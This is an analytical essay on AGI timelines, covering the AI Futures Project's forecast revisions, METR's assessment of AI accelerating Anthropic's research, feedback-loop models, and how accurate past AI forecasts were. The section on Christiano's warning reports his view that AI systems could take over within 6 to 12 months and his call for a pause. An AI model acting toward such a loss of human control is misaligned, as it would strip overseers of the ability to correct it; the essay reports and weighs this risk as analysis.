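| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | About 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
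| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was forecasting AGI around 2030. At the end of December the project released the AI Futures Model, which put AC years later than the original model had. This was mainly because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding, so human researchers would have to do more of the remaining work at their own speed. News reports exaggerated the change by presenting the new dates as a retreat from 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028, and it moved by about two years.

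The April 2026 revision moved his date for AC about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave four reasons: METR's enlarged set of tasks, strong results from three new models, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the task horizon needed for AC. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at Kokotajlo's old estimate and 40 at his new one.

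These reasons overlap, because they all rest at least partly on METR's measurements or on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR could place only between 5 and 66 hours. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also had some separate evidence. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and researchers at AI companies were standing by their early dates, though Kokotajlo's group gave those opinions only a little weight.

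In August the medians again moved about six months earlier. The authors called this a small change and said they had mainly gained somewhat more confidence in the dates, which no longer depended on a single method. They also judged that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AC, November 2027, is now less than a year after AI completely takes over coding in that scenario. His median for AGI is later because TED-AI requires much more than coding.

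All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, but they still differ widely on how late AC could arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it arrives by April 2030. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gives the same chance that it arrives by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. Lifland, who helped build the model and write the scenario, therefore gives a 10% chance that AI companies will still need human programmers in October 2070.

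## The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and the forecasts of 2027

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would let a company do without human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project concluded it would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from the models' own help.

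### Why the speed of research matters

Forecasters who extend a past trend are projecting from progress made by human researchers. If AI makes those researchers faster, progress will be faster than the trend, and the better AI that results may speed them up again. This effect is limited because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

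Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability takes *k* times as much research as the one before, and makes further research *m* times as fast. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (k ÷ m)

If *k* is 1.5 and *m* is 2, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the infinite series would take two years, so progress would become explosive until something else stopped it. If a shortage of computing power cuts *m* to 1.25, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and the company has to keep adding staff and computers to maintain its pace.

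AI can make AGI arrive sooner even in the second case. If AGI is four years of ordinary progress away and AI doubles the pace of progress throughout, AGI arrives in two years. An early date therefore requires only a large speed-up, while an explosion also requires *k* ÷ *m* to stay below one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

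To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader of METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

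The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

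When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which could happen without the leading models improving any faster. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison understates its progress. If Anthropic was only catching up, the finding would matter much less for AGI dates, because those depend on how fast the best models improve.

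The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by a different argument. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. If 8 of the year's 29 points came from the model's size, the other 21 would be 1.4 times the earlier 15. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump might be temporary, with later models falling back to a slower pace. This is less likely because the unreleased models kept scoring above the old trend after Mythos. However, dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well.

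In a reply to Ord reported by Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed it to show. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reported.

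Outsiders therefore have to treat the finding as expert testimony. METR is a fairly credible source. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders can't see that evidence, so they can't tell how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much from METR's judgement.

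### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, the speed-up due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The table shows how the result changes with each input.

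| Total speed-up | If AI causes half of the acceleration | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The most persuasive evidence that remains is the timing. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and a burst of hiring or a single research breakthrough would not easily explain why the faster pace has lasted a year. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now try many more.

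Some evidence points to causes other than AI. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. It also doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

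### Cotra's calculation, and Anthropic's own threshold

A doubling of overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, set out the reasoning the day after METR's report. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Her calculation has three steps:

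1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine.
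3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could do without AI.

Ten times the labour would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra stresses that this differs from having ten times the staff, since ten people seldom get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person.

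With algorithms supplying half of past growth, the first two steps reduce to a formula. For an overall speed-up of *s*,

labour speed-up = (2s − 1)²

This gives 9 for a doubling, 5.8 for the speed-up of 1.7 attributed to AI in METR's figures, and only 2.6 for an overall speed-up of 1.3. It also shows why METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, but even if AI had doubled the speed of everything researchers do, the formula would give an overall speed-up of just 1.2.

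Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In April, when the staff's estimate was fourfold, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

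Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a more objective measure. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. The conclusion assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which may not hold because AI can easily produce long-winded code.

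Cotra also thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress". The policy defines this as capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of its report, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

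In early November Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in a later filing the company said it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace and what it expected of its next models. Anthropic has seen all the evidence hidden from outsiders, so its agreement carries some weight. Investors may well pay more for a company that is getting faster, but the admission also puts pressure on Anthropic to adopt costly security measures. McCandlish had promised a separate analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. Outsiders could use that analysis to check the 1.7 if it shows how Anthropic separates AI's contribution from that of new staff and spending.

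### The AI Futures Project moves SAR to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the project's equivalent of AGI, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so what happens in 2027 will not show whether they were right if companies follow the post's advice to slow down or pause.

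Eli Lifland moved furthest, since his previous median for SAR was about 2030. A speed-up as large as 1.7 was unlikely so soon under the project's model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of one by November 2026 at less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues worked out the new dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
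| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of Tom Davidson's | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

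The last method gives an especially early date because in most of the remaining runs, AI is already about as good as a middling human researcher at choosing experiments. If the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moves later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in a typical run.

Discarding the runs that don't fit treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. Suppose METR's method would show a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who had trusted the model's 4% should then believe in the speed-up with a probability of

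(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

Lifland and colleagues did not reason this way, because they took the surprise as a sign that their model had been wrong. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They may be right that the model was wrong, in which case the surviving runs come from a faulty model. The simpler methods don't have this problem, and most of them still give dates in 2027.

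The argument takes a bigger leap in going from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them. The speed-up of 1.7 is for people working with AI, whereas SAR must work without people and outperform the best people working without AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life". An assistant might keep getting better at setting up experiments without learning which ones are worth running. The forecasts assume that this judgment, or research taste, improves along with test scores, but the tests use tasks that somebody else has chosen and defined.

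The figures on automation show the same difficulty. Under human supervision, Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research work early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2028, and Benjamin Todd's extrapolation reaches near-full automation by the end of 2027. But a company automates the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

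Lifland and colleagues also calculate that AI's contribution to research speed is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the project had judged overall progress slower than in the scenario, at 70 to 90% of its pace. The two estimates are compatible because the August one covered much more than research speed, so the new one does not show that overall progress is ahead of the scenario.

### Christiano's warning and Mowshowitz's dissent

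Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew, gave an even more urgent warning. After METR's report, he gave three days of talks and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better. That range is for a loss of human control rather than a median date for AGI, although he presumably thinks AI could be extremely capable by the end of 2027.

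Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she did not give that date as her median.

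These forecasters know one another and reacted to the same partly hidden report, so their agreement adds little to METR's evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli's reaction is more useful because he set out to test METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Without any slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

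Mowshowitz was also surprised that others were surprised. He points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, so he thinks forecasters should have revised their forecasts months sooner. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored that estimate. But Anthropic was assessing itself, and it was reasonable to give more weight to a similar figure from an outside group that had examined the data.

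### Naam's evidence from real research work

Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts for 2027 rest on the wrong measurements. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability, based on figures the companies have published on their own research work. The OpenAI estimate is generous because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

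Naam compares these lengths with what the capabilities index would predict. In METR's data, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in the index. Extending this relationship to the newest models gives nearly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the real figure, and a length 41 times the real figure for Google. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundred times too high.

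Part of the gap comes from METR timing newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on the same jobs. If OpenAI's times are for people who know the work, a job that takes them 16 minutes would take a newcomer 80 minutes to nearly five hours. METR's 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is within that range. The difference in who is timed could explain most of Naam's factor of 33, leaving a factor of roughly two to seven. At one doubling every four months, AI would close the rest of the gap in 4 to 11 months.

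Naam's finding about growth is harder to rebut. He reports that the length of task AI could reliably do at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If AI improves more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the gap between the two widens every month. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month requires 9.3 doublings, which would be complete in late 2029 if each took four months and in early 2032 if each took seven.

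However, four months is a short period, and the faster trend predicts only one doubling in that time. Researchers may also give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even while it becomes more useful. OpenAI could test this by giving successive models the same sample of real tasks.

Naam's data and METR's finding can both be right. A researcher who can hand over ten short jobs at once, and discard the failures with little effort, may work much faster even though AI can't manage a long project alone. METR was told that most of the gains came from this kind of assistance. But if AI reliably finishes only 15 minutes of work at a time, it is far from able to run a laboratory without people. Naam's figures are therefore a stronger objection to SAR in 2027 than to the speed-up of 1.7.

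Rodriguez gives one reason benchmarks might instead understate progress. AI's scores in mathematics are not improving much faster than before, yet models have begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. This shows that scores can miss important gains. But others can check a mathematical proof step by step, while the value of a research plan may not become clear until a company has spent months on it.

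### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI takes over all of AI research, progress need not accelerate further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats automation and acceleration as separate claims and divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if the three stages together are strong enough, meaning that *k* ÷ *m* is below one.

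Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. He thinks it rules out only the most pessimistic views of the second stage. Some economists expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent extra labour from making much difference. Yet progress has roughly doubled, although computing power has not grown faster than before.

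A shortage could still set in later. If researchers originally spent a fifth of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up everything else, the project can never go more than

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

times as fast. Cotra's square-root rule has no such ceiling, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing computing power. Researchers might manage this by designing smaller or better experiments. But some new algorithms may work only in very large models, as Davidson notes, and then no amount of clever planning would replace the larger training run.

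METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would become a major bottleneck over the following twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the part of METR's work that matters most to this argument.

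Researchers have also tried to model the feedback loop directly. In a July 2026 METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that it was still too weak. This is consistent with METR's later finding, because AI can double the pace of research even if each further gain is too small to bring the next one sooner. It also doesn't rule out an explosion later. A better model speeds up only the work that AI does, so the feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work from people.

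Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but remains uncertain, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. Without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. If AGI were ten years of ordinary progress away at that point, it would arrive in about three to five years.

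## Whose recent forecasts have been closest

The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace an AI company's human researchers in 2027, while the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI around the middle of the century. Nobody can check either date yet, but these groups and several others also forecast test scores, revenues and discoveries for the past few years, and some were much more accurate than others.

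In October 2026 Todd compared their forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because it supports his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, for which many readers accused him of believing company hype. He also scores his own forecasts, but he reports his mistakes, including two formal forecasts that were far too low.

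The table combines his figures with those of other graders. The forecasts from 2022 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from the institute, gives its LEAP panel's forecasts of scores on a set of hard programming problems.

| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
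|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | Happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
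| Todd, as a LEAP member, August 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, above most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
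| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median about 2054 | OpenAI claimed it in September 2026, not independently verified | Todd |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |
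| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Within three to six months | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Most forecasters | Large effects on growth and employment by now | No | None so far | Todd |

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's results in the mathematics olympiad and on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%.

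Experts therefore did better on AI, but these four questions are weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. All four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have got all of them wrong. Over the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

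An earlier contest gives a different ranking. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had professional forecasters predict the best score an AI model would reach on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) records their forecast as 12.7%, and many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then scored about 50%. Across Steinhardt's contests from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts, while superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated the results most. Although Steinhardt is an AI expert himself, he concluded, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did.

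Superforecasters earned their name on questions about subjects other than AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Expecting little to change is usually wise on political questions, but this habit probably hurt their forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

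### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

The LEAP panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts did not expect LiveCodeBench Pro scores to reach 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

The miss was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

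FrontierMath, a larger set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, is better evidence. Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026, but it had solved 40% by the end of 2025. He expected 97% in 2030, and AI had almost reached that by September 2026. Most of the panel had expected even less than he did. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that only 23% of the experts thought AI would solve the benchmark by 2030.

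The time horizon forecast shows where one of the errors came from. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median for the end of the year, 8.4 months later, was 3.4 hours. The doubling time this implies is

8.4 ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 7 months

This was METR's trend since 2019, although most recent estimates of the doubling time were nearer four months. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's own forecast of six. Superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours) gave forecasts similar to the experts'.

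Todd made the same mistake in early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two more points gives a forecast of 6% for the next year, while another doubling would give 8%. The error grows quickly over several years, at least until the score nears 100%.

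Forecasters also underestimated AI's use at work and its revenue, which are not tests that a laboratory can train a model to pass. Most LEAP members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Revenue reached, five months early, the level that superforecasters had forecast for the end of 2026. Revenue is the only question on which Todd may have been too optimistic. He expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

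### The famous open problem

The largest miss in the table is also the least certain. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median date researchers gave for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. If the solution is correct, the median was about 28 years too late.

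Mathematicians have not confirmed the result, and Todd thinks formal validation could take several years. But by October OpenAI was claiming to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems, and if even a few of its solutions to the important ones are correct, 2054 was still far too late. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also count if the question allows a human partner.

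Hardly anyone else did well either. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. AIgazine reports that LEAP's experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2030. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus has been right that AGI had not arrived on the dates its promoters gave, but he was probably wrong here about how far existing methods would go.

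### What company leaders promised

Company leaders made the boldest short-term claims. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code", and that within a year it might write "essentially all" of it.

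AI Forecast Ledger, which grades well-known public claims about AI, marks all three as missed. By September 2026 it had settled five claims and counted only one hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and some of the grades depend on interpretation. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to prove wrong. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In January 2026, ten months after Amodei's forecast, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, estimated that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Amodei's forecast was therefore perhaps only months late for Anthropic, but it was plainly wrong for the world's code as a whole.

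Todd judges the leaders less harshly because he asks how late they were. He writes that readers would have done pretty well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18. Because this rule allows up to three times the promised wait, it gives long forecasts much more extra time. Musk's wait of about 20 months could stretch to 60, until the spring of 2029. The rule works better on Amodei's claim at Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. AI would need to do so by January 2029 at the latest.

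### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors and others

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. Its authors estimate that progress overall has been 70 to 90% as fast as they predicted, but some of their predictions were far too high and others far too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, which didn't happen until October. It slightly underestimated revenue in 2025 and greatly underestimated it in 2026. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months.

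Grades like these depend heavily on which predictions are checked. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, found that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were only about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* looked at two tests of AI agents and suggested that progress the scenario expected in three months might take six.

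Being on schedule early is also weak evidence for a forecast in which progress keeps accelerating. At the start of 2026 the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' original model. That version reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. If the actual horizon doubled every four months from 3.1 hours in May, it would be about 12 hours by then, a tenth of the model's figure.

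AI Futures Project has done well against other forecasters on shorter-range questions. In a survey at the start of 2025 about AI progress that year, three members who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Members who did badly may have been less willing to be named. The three named members' worst answers overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks.

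That survey is the best counterexample to Todd's claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. But they were forecasting only one year ahead, and presumably followed AI closely enough to enter the survey. Todd's claim is more convincing for forecasts made several years ahead by people with a wider range of interests.

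### Jobs, agents and robots

Forecasters were most accurate where they expected little to happen. Todd, like most others, predicted that AI would have no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and it has had none. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 in the jobs most exposed to AI, although companies were hiring young people more slowly. They estimated that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but that people used them for only 33%.

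Most groups expect AI's effect on economic growth to stay small for some time. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They expected moderate AI progress until 2030 to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%.

Agents for everyday tasks caught on more slowly than their makers had hoped. Observer reports that agent-run web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and that a checkout service inside ChatGPT disappointed Walmart. *AI 2027* predicted that personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use in 2025 while specialised coding agents began to change programming, and both predictions came true. Few forecasts about robots have been settled apart from Rodney Brooks's, and his doubts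 about useful robots in the home have held up so far.

These results barely distinguish people who forecast early AGI dates from people who forecast late ones. Todd thought AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

### Whether the errors carry over to AGI dates

A group that underestimated benchmark scores may also have dated AGI too late. Forecasters often connect the two. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows for FrontierMath. If someone based an AGI date on a rate of progress that was too low, the date should be earlier.

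How far it should move is much less clear. LEAP's experts gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and their conditional median for AGI was 2050. If the four-month trend held after May, AI would pass eight hours by the end of 2026, about four years early. Suppose the work that remains after that point still takes the twenty years they expected. AGI then moves from 2050 to 2046. Suppose instead that they overestimated every wait by the same factor. They expected about 4.7 years for something that took 0.7, so their wait of 24.7 years for AGI shrinks to

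24.7 × 0.7 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 3.7 years

and AGI arrives in early 2030. The same error supports either date, and the choice depends on whether the last part of human work resembles eight-hour programming tasks.

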